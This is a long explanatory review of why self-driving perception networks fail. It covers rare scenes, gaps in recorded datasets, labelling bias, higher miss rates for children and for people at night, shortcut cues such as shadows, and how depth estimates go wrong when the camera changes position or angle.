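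School traffic adds more variations. A car should obey a crossing guard's stop paddle when it is held out but ignore it when it hangs at the guard's side. It should stop for the sign on a school bus only when the sign is extended. Koopman also asks what happens if a student at the kerb wears a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. The network might detect a pedestrian, a stop sign or both.

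These examples support the claim that rare scenes need not contain anything exotic. Koopman's definition of an edge case is less helpful. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, as well as any mistake by a car without an equipment defect. Under this definition, a car without a defect can never fail on a scene that its training covered well. A list of failures also cannot be evidence that the tail is heavy, because every failure would be an edge case in World A too.

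In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 commentary in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng argue that people use "long tail" too loosely and that the exact shape of the distribution is not the essential problem. They use *curse of rarity* to mean that safety-critical events are rare and also occur in a space with a great many variables. Their 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explains why the number of variables matters. Each additional variable spreads the same amount of data more thinly over the possibilities. If each variable needs ten sample values, two variables need 100 samples and ten variables need 10 billion.

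Rarity also disrupts training. At each step, the training software usually takes a small random batch of examples and uses it to estimate how to adjust the network. If one example in a million is safety-critical, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 contain no critical examples. A batch that does contain one may then produce a large adjustment. Liu and Feng prove that if one in every n examples is critical, the variance of the estimated adjustment is at least n times what it would be with the contributions of ordinary examples removed.

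The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the adjustment on average. This is a fair approximation for Liu and Feng's own example, a model that learns to make other vehicles behave dangerously in tests. It fits perception less well, because much of what a network learns about shapes and distances comes from ordinary traffic. The factor of a million is therefore too pessimistic for a pedestrian detector. The imbalance is still worrying because, according to the commentary, safety-critical perception often involves more than a million ordinary examples for each rare one, while the usual data-rebalancing methods work for ratios below about a thousand. The imbalance grows as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from.

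Liu and Feng are right that the shape of the tail matters little for training. Ten examples of each kind in World A would also have little effect among millions of ordinary ones unless developers gave them extra weight. But the shape strongly affects how long it takes to find the problems. Worlds A and B have the same surprise rate, yet finding the problems in World B takes 10,000 times as much driving.

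### Measuring completeness from recorded driving

Several research groups have tried to work out when a collection of recorded scenes is complete. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, suggest dividing the number of tests a system has passed safely by the minimum number required for its operational design domain, but nobody knows that minimum.

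Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat finding every type of driving scenario as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets someone has to buy to get every picture in a series. They sort recorded driving into types, such as a lane change or a cut-in, and work out how common each type is. Then they add an imaginary unseen type, choose its probability, and simulate random draws until every type has come up. If the real collection is larger than the number of draws needed, and no new type has appeared, they conclude that there is probably no unseen type at least as common as the imaginary one.

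| Probability of the imaginary type, per recorded scenario | Scenarios needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 to 333,000 | about 460,000 to 513,000 |

These results are for collections in which the imaginary type is the rarest. Whether the collection already contained 15 types or 45 made almost no difference, because the rarest type takes by far the longest to find. The 95% figures are close to 3 divided by the probability, the rule RAND applied to miles driven without a death.

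Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that they invented three of their four collections and based the other on American driving data that people had sorted by hand into six types, so it could not reveal a seventh. Their method also assumes independent samples, and different sorting software may produce different types. They add that someone who keeps recording in the flatlands is unlikely to find scenarios common in the mountains.

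The guarantee also applies to each missing type separately. Suppose 1,000 further types each have a probability of 1 in 100,000. Each is too rare to matter in a search for types with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but together they make up 1% of all scenarios. A Good-Turing count would reveal the problem. In a collection of 50,000 scenarios, about 300 of these types would appear exactly once, which gives an estimated missing mass of about 0.6%. Reporting both calculations would be sensible.

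De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, used highD, a public dataset of real traffic recorded by drones above six German motorway sites. It covers more than 40,000 kilometres of driving by over 100,000 vehicles. Software found more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle ahead slowing down. The researchers also used 18 tags, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle in the left lane, and found at least ten examples of every category with every tag. Coverage was therefore 100%, measured as the share of category and tag combinations with enough examples, without weighting by exposure or risk.

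A second measure of coverage was the share of recorded moments that belonged to at least one of the ten scenarios, which was about 75%. Adding one broad category, a car with no vehicle ahead of it, would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also cover every moment but miss important details.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to create the categories from the same drone recordings, then applied Hauer's method. They describe a trade-off between how well the categories group similar traffic and how much data a complete collection requires. Their approach relies less on experts, but someone still has to choose the number of categories in advance. The software then assigns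 each scenario to the nearest category, however poor the match, so even a truly new scene would be placed in an existing category.

These studies provide little evidence about perception, because HighD contains the paths of cars and trucks, with no mattresses, cyclists or lens glare. Its rarest scenarios are also fairly common by the standards of road safety. At roughly ten scenarios per mile, a type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 occurs about once every 10,000 miles, a hundred times as often as a scene that occurs once per million miles.

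### Whether unseen means unsafe

The heavy-tail argument is weak where it treats each kind of surprise as a separate problem, because a network that has learned something more general may handle a scene it has never seen. Tech Brew (2026) reports the view that a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons can deal with new situations by reasoning about them, and that self-driving cars could do the same as they rely less on hand-written rules. Liu and Feng also list better generalisation as a possible solution. They note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and suggest that models trained on huge amounts of text and images could supply the missing background knowledge, though such models sometimes produce false information. Waymo says that it trains large models with a broad understanding of the world and transfers this to the smaller models in its cars.

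The comparison with a teenager shows that a driver need not have met every scene on the road, though it is a little unfair because a sixteen-year-old has had sixteen years to learn what people, animals and furniture look like. If World B's million kinds of rare scene were unfamiliar to the network but it still handled 99% of its encounters with them, the car would fail once per million miles rather than once per 10,000. Getting the same improvement by driving and fixing one kind at a time would take about 46 billion miles.

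Generalisation could also let one fix work for several kinds of scene. Suppose World B's kinds fall into 1,000 families, and a fix for one kind works for its whole family. After 10 million miles, the developers would have fixed about 63% of the families, and surprises would occur once every 27,000 miles. With only 100 families, World B would behave exactly like World A.

Koopman argues that machine learning has no common sense and tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar scenes. He also notes that robotaxi companies use remote staff to help with situations the car cannot resolve. Their need for this help is good evidence that generalisation is incomplete, but it does not give the number that matters, which is how often a network fails on a kind of scene it has not seen.

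Developers could measure how well a network handles unfamiliar kinds of rare scene by removing entire kinds from the training data, retraining the network and testing it on what they removed. If it failed about as often on the removed kinds as on those it had trained on, a large missing mass would be much less alarming. If it failed far more often, Koopman's argument would apply almost in full. Developers should repeat the test with scenes sorted into broader and narrower kinds, because a network that has never seen a sofa on the road may still have seen an armchair. They should also count how often the car fails the first time it meets a new kind on the road, and check whether that rate falls from one software version to the next. The road data matter because developers can only remove kinds that someone has already found, and these may be easier than the ones still missing.

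## How recorded driving is selected and labelled, and whom the networks miss

A fleet can drive past a rare scene many times without its network ever learning from it. Cars record far more than anyone could label, so developers keep a small part of the recordings and label a smaller part still. After a car has met a scene, three more things have to happen before the scene becomes a training example. The car has to save and upload the recording, someone has to pick out the clip, and an annotator has to label what matters in it. The expected number of examples is

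examples = encounters × u × m × a

where u is the share of encounters that the cars upload, m is the share of those that developers choose for labelling, and a is the share of those that annotators label correctly. Because the shares multiply, small disadvantages grow. If people in wheelchairs are half as likely as other pedestrians to get through each of the three steps, they will be an eighth as common in the training data as they are on the road. Uploading ten times as much and choosing it in the same way would not change that proportion.

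### Where and when the cars drive

The choice of roads and hours comes first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared five public datasets that many researchers use to train and test perception networks:

| Dataset | Recorded in | Rain | Night | Types of object labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | no | no | 8 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | no | yes | 17 |
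| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | yes | yes | 23 |
| Lyft Level 5 | Palo Alto | no | no | 9 |
| Waymo Open | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | yes | yes | 4 |

Even datasets that include bad weather may have little of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, examined 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States and found too few with fog or snow to analyse. Among the images with labelled pedestrians, they could identify 277 as rainy and 3,800 as dry.

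*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) distinguishes *selection bias*, a tendency to favour certain kinds of image, from *capture bias*, which arises when everyone photographs objects in similar ways. A recording car's cameras are fixed in place, which builds in capture bias, and a network can come to rely on the cameras' position. The bias can also change over time because, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, ageing alters a sensor's readings.

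Selection bias can affect which people appear in a dataset, as well as which weather. Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained on data from rain or construction zones, where people most often wear yellow. Such a system could learn to classify anything yellow as a road sign. If so, people in yellow were left out as a side effect of a reasonable decision to record in good weather and away from roadworks. Koopman gives no failure rate and does not name the system, and the cause is an inference, though a plausible one. A company that recorded only in summer would similarly miss people in heavy parkas.

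### Which moments the cars upload

A company's own test cars can bring full recordings back to a depot. Customers' cars usually have to send short clips over a mobile or home connection, so software in the car selects what to send. It may save a clip when the driver brakes hard or takes over, when two sensors give conflicting readings, or when the network's confidence in its output is low. Developers can also request a particular kind of scene from the fleet, such as stop signs half hidden by trees.

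These triggers favour events that someone or something reacted to, so supervised fleets are better at collecting errors with immediate consequences than errors in general. A driver who takes over because the car is heading for a pedestrian produces a useful clip. If the network misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nobody brakes and the car may send nothing, although the same mistake could be fatal if the pedestrian were in the road.

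Developers then search the uploads for clips to label, a step they call *data mining*. They may search by rule (every clip with a school bus), by similarity to a known failure, or by the network's own uncertainty. Searching by similarity works well once a failure is known. Searching by uncertainty is supposed to find unknown failures, but it can be circular because it depends on the same network that produces them.

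Suppose the cars upload any clip in which the network reports an object with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.7. The fleet passes 1,000 cyclists towing trailers and 1,000 people in yellow raincoats, and the network gets 400 of each wrong. Its confidence is usually middling when it gets the cyclists wrong, so 300 of those 400 errors fall within the range. It mislabels the people in raincoats as road signs, usually with a confidence of about 0.95, so only six of those errors fall within the range. The new training data contain 50 times as many errors about trailers as about raincoats, even though the network makes both equally often.

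After retraining, the network handles trailers better and the cars upload fewer uncertain clips. But the raincoat errors remain, and the next round of mining will miss them for the same reason. If the developers also built their test set from mined clips, these errors would barely affect the test score. A pedestrian the network doesn't report at all is even harder to find, because there is no confidence score to search for.

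Developers can find a network's confident errors by using evidence that doesn't depend on its confidence. Lidar may return points from a solid object where the camera network reports nothing. A person whom the network detects at 20 metres must have been there a second earlier, so software can go back and mark the earlier frames as misses. Checking earlier frames doesn't help if the network misses someone at every distance, and a lidar network trained on the same labels may miss the same people. Labelling a random sample of ordinary driving avoids both problems, but it is a poor way to find rare errors, though it works well for common ones. If a confident error occurs in one clip in 100,000, annotators would have to go through about 300,000 random clips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

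### What the labels leave out

Annotators need a list of classes before they can start. In the table above, these lists range from four types of object to 23. With a short list, annotators get more examples per class and disagree less, but the network isn't trained to make distinctions that the list leaves out, such as between a pedestrian and a road worker directing traffic. Torralba and Efros call the resulting errors *label bias*, which includes cases where categories are poorly defined and two annotators give the same thing different names.

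An annotator could reasonably label someone pushing a bicycle, like the woman killed in Tempe, as a pedestrian, a bicycle, or both. Uber's software also assumed how each class would move, for instance that an object classed as "other" was stationary, so the class it assigned her helped determine whether it predicted that she would enter the car's path.

The NTSB also found that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, and the woman was crossing away from any crosswalk. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have helped the system classify her consistently, but they would not have changed the rule that objects classified as "other" stay still or the assumption about where people cross. Both assumptions hold for most traffic, which is probably why testing did not expose them.

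Annotators also leave some objects unlabelled. Many projects tell them to skip objects that are very small, distant or mostly hidden, because drawing careful boxes takes time and guesses make poor labels. Wang and colleagues found that even a detector trained on KITTI did badly on KITTI cars 50 to 70 metres away, and suggested that the dataset has very few labelled examples at that distance. If software draws the first set of boxes and people only correct them, people are also more likely to miss objects that the software missed.

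Leaving a pedestrian unlabelled in a training image can harm the network more than leaving the image out of the dataset. Unless the developers mark that part of the image to be ignored, the loss function treats it as background and penalises the network for detecting a person there, which trains the network to miss similar people.

Background is also a source of bias, which Torralba and Efros call *negative set bias*. A network learns to recognise cars partly from examples of things that are not cars, and no dataset can include them all. Torralba and Efros trained detectors on each of six datasets, then tested them on cars or people from the same dataset against background drawn from all six. For three popular datasets, performance fell by about 20% because some of the unfamiliar background looked like the object. On the road, this kind of error would produce false positives and phantom braking.

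### Guessing which dataset an image came from

If two datasets were both fair samples of the same world, nobody should be able to tell which of them a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this in a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections and trained a simple classifier to name the source. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they used only cropped images of cars from five of the datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, for example, and another had many racing cars.

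These differences affected detection accuracy. Torralba and Efros trained detectors on each of the six datasets and tested them on all six. Average precision for detecting people was 71.1% on the dataset that supplied the training images and 45.6% on the others.

The problem persists with newer methods and larger datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern neural networks and three huge collections of web images. The network identified the right source for 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. In a control, they drew all the "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network could then only memorise individual images, so the high score reflects real differences between the collections.

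But those differences may not be differences of content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers had scored 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. A network that small is unlikely to have beaten the experts by analysing the scenes better. They found that the collections store images at different resolutions, and that resizing them to a common size leaves traces that a network can detect. Networks could identify the source even when the images were computer-generated patterns without any objects. When they instead grouped images by content, using a network trained to ignore such traces, the groups matched the datasets barely better than chance.

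This is a serious objection to reading the 84.7% as a measure of content bias, but the grouping test is rather insensitive. If one collection were 60% city streets and another 40%, sorting the images perfectly into city and country would identify the right collection only 60% of the time, yet that difference could matter for training. Traces of the camera are also a practical problem for driving, because a network that depends on them may fail when the manufacturer changes the camera.

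Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*, played the game with five datasets for detecting lane markings, and a network could tell them apart. The researchers, who worked at Ford, then measured what happened when a network moved from one dataset to another. Their score combines precision and recall:

| Task and training data | Score on the same dataset | Score on another |
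|---|---|---|
| Empty parking slots, one car park in Dearborn | 91.4% | 0% (a car park in Palo Alto) |
| Lanes, motorways by day (TuSimple) | 85.6% | 3.2% (CULane) |
| Lanes, mixed roads and lighting (CULane) | 60.9% | 49.8% (TuSimple) |

The parking result is extreme because all the training images showed the same car park in daylight. The lane results are more informative. When each network was tested on its own dataset, the one trained on the narrow dataset scored higher than the one trained on the varied dataset, but it lost much more when tested on other data and was nearly useless there. A high score on a dataset may partly mean that the dataset is easy. Adding synthetic images to the training data recovered some of the loss in the first two cases, though the scores stayed low.

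### What goes wrong when a detector moves

A detector's score can drop sharply on a new dataset even when it still finds the objects. Wang and colleagues trained lidar-based car detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the others. At the easiest of three difficulty levels, a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 11.9% on Waymo's data, compared with 85.3% for one trained on Waymo's data. The test counted a car as found only if the intersection over union of the predicted and labelled boxes exceeded 0.7. When the researchers lowered this threshold below 0.4 and tested on KITTI, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, because they were finding the cars but drawing boxes of the wrong size.

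The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a five-metre pickup truck, and in Germany it was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf. Lidar measures only the near sides of a car, so the network has to estimate the rest of its shape from the cars in its training data. If a predicted box has the right centre but is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low, its intersection over union is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, and the test counts the car as missed.

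| Average precision for cars, easiest level | Tested on Waymo | Tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same dataset | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| Trained on the other dataset | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| The same, with the true box sizes filled in | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| After rescaling the cars in the training data to the local average size | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| After extra training on 10 local scenes | 70.9% | 67.0% |

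The third row uses the correct answers, so it is only a diagnosis, but it shows that size explains most of the loss. The last two rows are practical remedies, and ten labelled scenes cost very little. This helps a company that moves to a new country, at least for cars. Wang and colleagues studied only cars, and an average size doesn't help with an object that the network has never learned to recognise. Size errors can also cause harm even when the detector finds the car. A planner given a truck length that is a metre too short may cut in too early behind or in front of the truck.

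More recent cross-dataset tests still show large drops. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), which introduces a new collection of driving scenes for estimating distances from camera images, reports one of the largest. The share of estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance was above 98% on KITTI but below 25% on the new data, and three networks of very different design all fell to about the same level. The paper's explanation is that networks trained on KITTI had learned the road shapes, motion and camera properties of one recording car in Karlsruhe. The creators of a new dataset have some interest in showing that the old ones are inadequate. This kind of score can also exaggerate the damage, because a network that judged every distance 30% too long would score zero, although a single correction would fix it. Even so, a car that misjudged most distances this badly would be dangerous until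 someone made that correction.

Two other tests from 2025 ran detectors trained on nuScenes on other data. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested single-camera detectors on images from a robot with its camera 0.75 metres above the ground, half the height of the nuScenes camera. Performance was very low for both cars and pedestrians, though this is a larger change than most a car company would make. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) used lidar data from road vehicles and still found a considerable drop in performance. Adapting the detector to the new data recovered much of the loss. The best adapted version reached an average precision of 54.8% at the same strict 0.7 threshold, but did not match a detector trained fully on the new data.

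Part of any such drop may come from the labels. If one dataset has a class for vans and another counts them as cars, a detector can classify a van sensibly and still be marked wrong. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) therefore separates the effect of different class lists from that of different images. Earlier results that did not do this may overstate how badly networks perform in new places. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) introduces a benchmark that trains detectors on video from Waymo, nuScenes or Lyft and tests them on the other two and on a fourth dataset, ONCE, which is used only for testing. Its maps of labelled objects show that where objects appear around the car also differs markedly between datasets.

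### Children, women at night and skin tone

Differences between datasets are easy to see because researchers can swap one for another. Differences between people inside one dataset stay hidden until someone labels the groups. Li and colleagues did this by hand for four sets of street images, then ran eight pedestrian detectors on them:

| Group | People in the images | Average share missed |
|---|---|---|
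| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75% |
| Children | 591 | 43.89% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.32% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.52% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.15% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.71% |

All of these were research detectors tested on single camera images. The results do not measure the performance of cars on sale or robotaxis, which see a person in many successive frames and often with other sensors. However, the test left out the hardest cases, because it included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed.

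All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Even the detector that missed the fewest people, a general object detector called Cascade R-CNN, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. With 591 children, chance could shift a miss rate like the 44% average for children by about four percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap.

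Body size is the main confounder. Children fill fewer pixels, and Li and colleagues show that the people the detectors missed tended to have small boxes. They checked whether the imbalance in numbers mattered by removing up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap between children and adults hardly changed. This test does not show whether the networks had seen too few children in training. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image would help to separate the effect of size from that of too few training examples. The answer would affect the remedy, because a sharper camera helps with small figures, while more training pictures of children help with unfamiliar shapes and movements.

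At night the detectors missed 63% of the children and 38% of the adults, though only about 70 children appeared in the night images. The average age gap was about 21 percentage points in dry weather and about 22 in rain. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer showed a significant gap in rain, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. But the reported percentages are consistent with a total of only 20 children in the rainy images, which were probably too few to establish a significant gap.

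By day, the detectors missed about 17% of both women and men. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Clothing or height could explain the gap, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

The average gap between skin tones was 0.44 percentage points, which was not significant. Three of the general object detectors did show significant differences, but they missed people with lighter skin more often. The study is therefore not evidence that detectors overlook people with darker skin, but it does not rule this out either. With only 789 people in the smaller group, a gap of three points could easily go undetected in the weaker detectors. All 3,513 people with a skin-tone label came from one American dataset. The European images contained too few people with darker skin to analyse, so where the cars had driven also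 limited what the researchers could test.

### People who use wheelchairs and other mobility aids

Li and colleagues did not measure results for disabled people because they considered disability too hard to identify reliably from a car's camera images. Sample size is another obstacle, because estimating a miss rate of around 25% to within five percentage points takes nearly 300 people. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the roughly 20,000 people in Li's images would include about 20 wheelchair users, and annotators would have to label nearly 300,000 pedestrians to find enough.

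Label schemes make the gap worse. The nuScenes dataset has a separate class for wheelchairs, but its standard detection benchmark scores only ten of the 23 classes and leaves wheelchairs out, so a detector could miss every wheelchair without lowering its score. When someone uses a walking frame or mobility scooter, an annotator has to decide whether the person and the device are one object or two, as with the woman and her bicycle in Tempe. None of this shows that detectors miss wheelchair users more often. Finding out would take staged recordings or a deliberate search through a fleet's data, because a random sample of the usual size contains too few wheelchair users.

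### Reflective clothing and cars on sale

Some evidence about reflective clothing comes from cars that people can buy. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for the IIHS. Each car drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, with or without extra lighting. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show how a body moves. The Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

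Neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which are meant to make a person easier to see. The Mazda cut its speed by 30% when the dummy wore plain black and was lit only by low beams. Streetsblog USA (2025) adds that the Honda also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time. Road workers wear similar strips, so these two systems may give the least help to people who rely on their clothing to be seen.

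The test covered automatic emergency braking, a last resort in ordinary cars, not a self-driving system. It used only three car models and a dummy instead of a person. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the sensors were inadequate or the detection software could not handle the variety of clothing. Training data with few reflective strips at night could explain the result, just as a lack of roadworks in the data could explain Koopman's yellow-clothing case, but so could a camera dazzled by the reflections. The Forester's results do show that a car already on sale could do the task.

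IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads, and that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

Safety ratings can have the same gaps as training data. AutoInformed reports that the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and that the CR-V had earned the institute's "advanced" rating for preventing pedestrian crashes at night. A carmaker that relied on that test would not have learned that its system might miss a road worker wearing reflective strips.

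## Cues that networks use in place of the object

A network can fail even on objects its training data cover well, because it may have learned to recognise them from cues other than the objects themselves. Almost every car in KITTI, a dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, has a dark shadow beneath it. A network that detected only dark bands on the road would find nearly all of those cars. Because the loss depends only on the network's outputs, this network's loss would be about as low as that of a network that had learned what a car looks like.

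Such a cue, called a *shortcut*, predicts the right answer in the training data but does not define the object, and it fails when conditions change. Suppose 99% of the cars in a training set have a shadow. Once the network detects cars by their shadows, only the other 1% add much to the average loss, so further training may change little. The network would also find 99% of the cars in a test set from the same recordings, but only half the cars on a road where the other half have no visible shadow.

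Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that networks tend to learn the easier features when these are enough for correct answers. More data may not solve the problem, which the paper notes persists if the collected images share a bias such as similar backgrounds.

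### Distance from the position on the road

A single camera image contains no direct measurement of distance, but on a flat road there is a simple way to work it out. Suppose the camera is h metres above the road and has a focal length of f pixels. The line of sight to a point y pixels below the horizon drops y/f metres for every metre forward, so it reaches the road at a distance of

Z = f × h / y

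With f = 1,000, h = 1.5 metres and y = 50, the distance is 30 metres. The formula works for any object that stands on the road, familiar or not, as long as the camera's height and the position of the horizon are correct.

When a car brakes, its nose dips and everything in the image moves up. A tilt of half a degree shifts the image by about 9 pixels. If the software still uses the old horizon, it overestimates the distance to objects ahead when the car needs to stop.

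| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Estimate with the camera tilted down 0.5° | Estimate with the camera tilted up 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 100 | 16.4 m | 13.8 m |
| 30 m | 50 | 36.3 m | 25.5 m |
| 60 m | 25 | 92.2 m | 44.5 m |

A wrong camera height scales all estimated distances by the same factor. If the camera is 2.26 metres up, about right for a truck, but the software assumes 1.5 metres, every object seems a third closer than it is.

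Software could instead estimate distance from the object's apparent size. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall who is 30 metres away fills 57 pixels from head to foot. A child of 1.1 metres at the same distance fills only 37, and would seem to be 46 metres away if the network assumed an adult. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoIn3D* that apparent size also depends on the lens. If the focal length were 1,200 pixels instead, a network that had learned sizes from the old lens would underestimate distances by 17%.

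### What depth networks learned from KITTI

A depth network estimates a distance for every pixel of an image. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four such networks, all trained on KITTI, to find out which cue the networks use. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into empty spaces in others, at up to three times the original distance. In one set of images, each car moved towards the horizon and shrank, as a real car would. In another it moved but kept its size, and in a third it shrank but stayed in place.

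All four networks estimated a car's distance from its position on the road and did not use its size. Their estimates were still roughly right when the car moved without shrinking, but did not change when it shrank in place, even to a third of its original size.

The researchers imitated a tilting camera by cropping the images up to 30 pixels higher or lower, equivalent to two or three degrees. All four networks responded to the tilt but underestimated it. In an earlier version of the paper, van Dijk and de Croon report that the depth map of one network, MonoDepth, reflected 71% of the shift. If a network corrected for 71% of the half-degree tilt in the table, it would place an object 30 metres away at 28.6 or 31.6 metres, and one 60 metres away at about 54 or 67. These errors are far smaller than with no correction, but still worrying at long range.

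The researchers also pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which appears in the training data. MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where they stood. When the researchers added a black shadow under each, the network detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. The network still detected a car with its middle cut out, but when the bottom edge was also removed, it detected two thin objects where the sides were. A thick black bottom edge was enough for the network to estimate distance fairly accurately, but a white edge with similar contrast against the road was not.

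These pasted images show that MonoDepth relied on a feature that an object can lack, but not how often a network would miss a real fridge on the road, which would usually cast some shadow. MonoDepth also seemed to estimate the distance to unfamiliar shapes from their lowest edge, which could cause errors with anything that hangs above the road. For an overhanging load whose lowest edge is 1 metre up and 15 metres away, the ground formula gives a distance of 45 metres.

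These networks are old, and newer ones do better. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the tests on DPT, which has a more recent design. DPT still used the point where an object meets the ground to estimate depth, but it also used the object's size. It coped better with tilt and detected the fridge even when it had no shadow. The improvement may not come from the design, because DPT had trained on a large mixture of datasets from different cameras before it trained on KITTI.

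Changes to the camera remain difficult even for more recent depth networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine networks on computer-generated scenes with objects such as chairs and cacti, changing one aspect at a time. Their measure of how much the error varied averaged 0.18 when the lighting changed, 0.42 when the camera rolled to one side, and 0.55 when it zoomed while moving to keep the object the same size in the image. None were driving scenes, but a carmaker makes a similar change when it fits a different lens.

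### Moving the camera to another car

Carmakers would like to use one network in many car models, whose cameras sit at different heights and angles. The previous section's comparisons between datasets cannot isolate the effect of the camera, because the streets and cars differ too. Simulators can repeat the same scene with only the camera moved.

In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) tested networks that turn camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above. They trained each network on 25,000 images from CARLA, an open driving simulator, all taken from the same camera position. When they lowered the camera's pitch by 10 degrees, the overlap between the predicted and true maps fell by 17% for one network, Cross View Transformers.

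This network receives the camera's position and angle as an input, but it learned to ignore that input because the simulated camera never varied in training. When the researchers trained it on real recordings, small differences in calibration were enough for it to learn to use the input, though it still did not generalise to new camera positions. Giving a network the information it needs is therefore not enough if it can reach a low training loss without using it.

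The other network tested, from *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020), calculates where each pixel's line of sight goes and adds up the results in vertical columns. Changes in camera height had relatively little effect on it. When the camera turned sideways, the network's map turned by the same angle, an error that software can correct afterwards. Errors from changes in pitch could not be corrected as easily.

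Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined height more closely in *CHARM3R*, also using CARLA. They trained car detectors with the camera at the height of an ordinary car and tested them at heights ranging from a small delivery robot to a truck. The table gives the average precision of one detector, GUP Net, and several variants. A match required an intersection over union of 0.7, except in the second row.

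| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| GUP Net, with a match at 0.5 | 41.7% | 76.5% | 41.0% |
| GUP Net, with the true depths filled in | 34.8% | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| CHARM3R, simple average of two depth estimates | 19.5% | 55.7% | 27.3% |
| CHARM3R, learned average | 8.3% | 56.5% | 9.5% |
| GUP Net, trained at the height of the test | 71.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |

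The second row shows that GUP Net still detected many of the cars but placed their boxes slightly off. With the higher camera, its estimates placed cars 0.63 metres too close on average. If it had used only the ground formula with the old camera height, the error would have been a third of the distance, so it must have used other cues as well.

CHARM3R reduces the error by averaging two depth estimates. The network's usual estimate is too short when the camera is higher. The estimate from the ground formula, with the new height entered, was too long in the tests. The formula should be exact on a flat road if the height and the contact point, where the car meets the road, are right. The paper's proof that the formula overestimates depends on dropping a term that is not small. The formula more likely overestimated because the network's predicted contact point did not shift as far as it should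 have.

In the fifth row, Kumar and colleagues used weights for the two estimates that were learned during training. The result was slightly better at the training height but lost nearly all the benefit at other heights. The ground formula alone is less accurate at the training height, so training did not reward the protection it offers at other heights.

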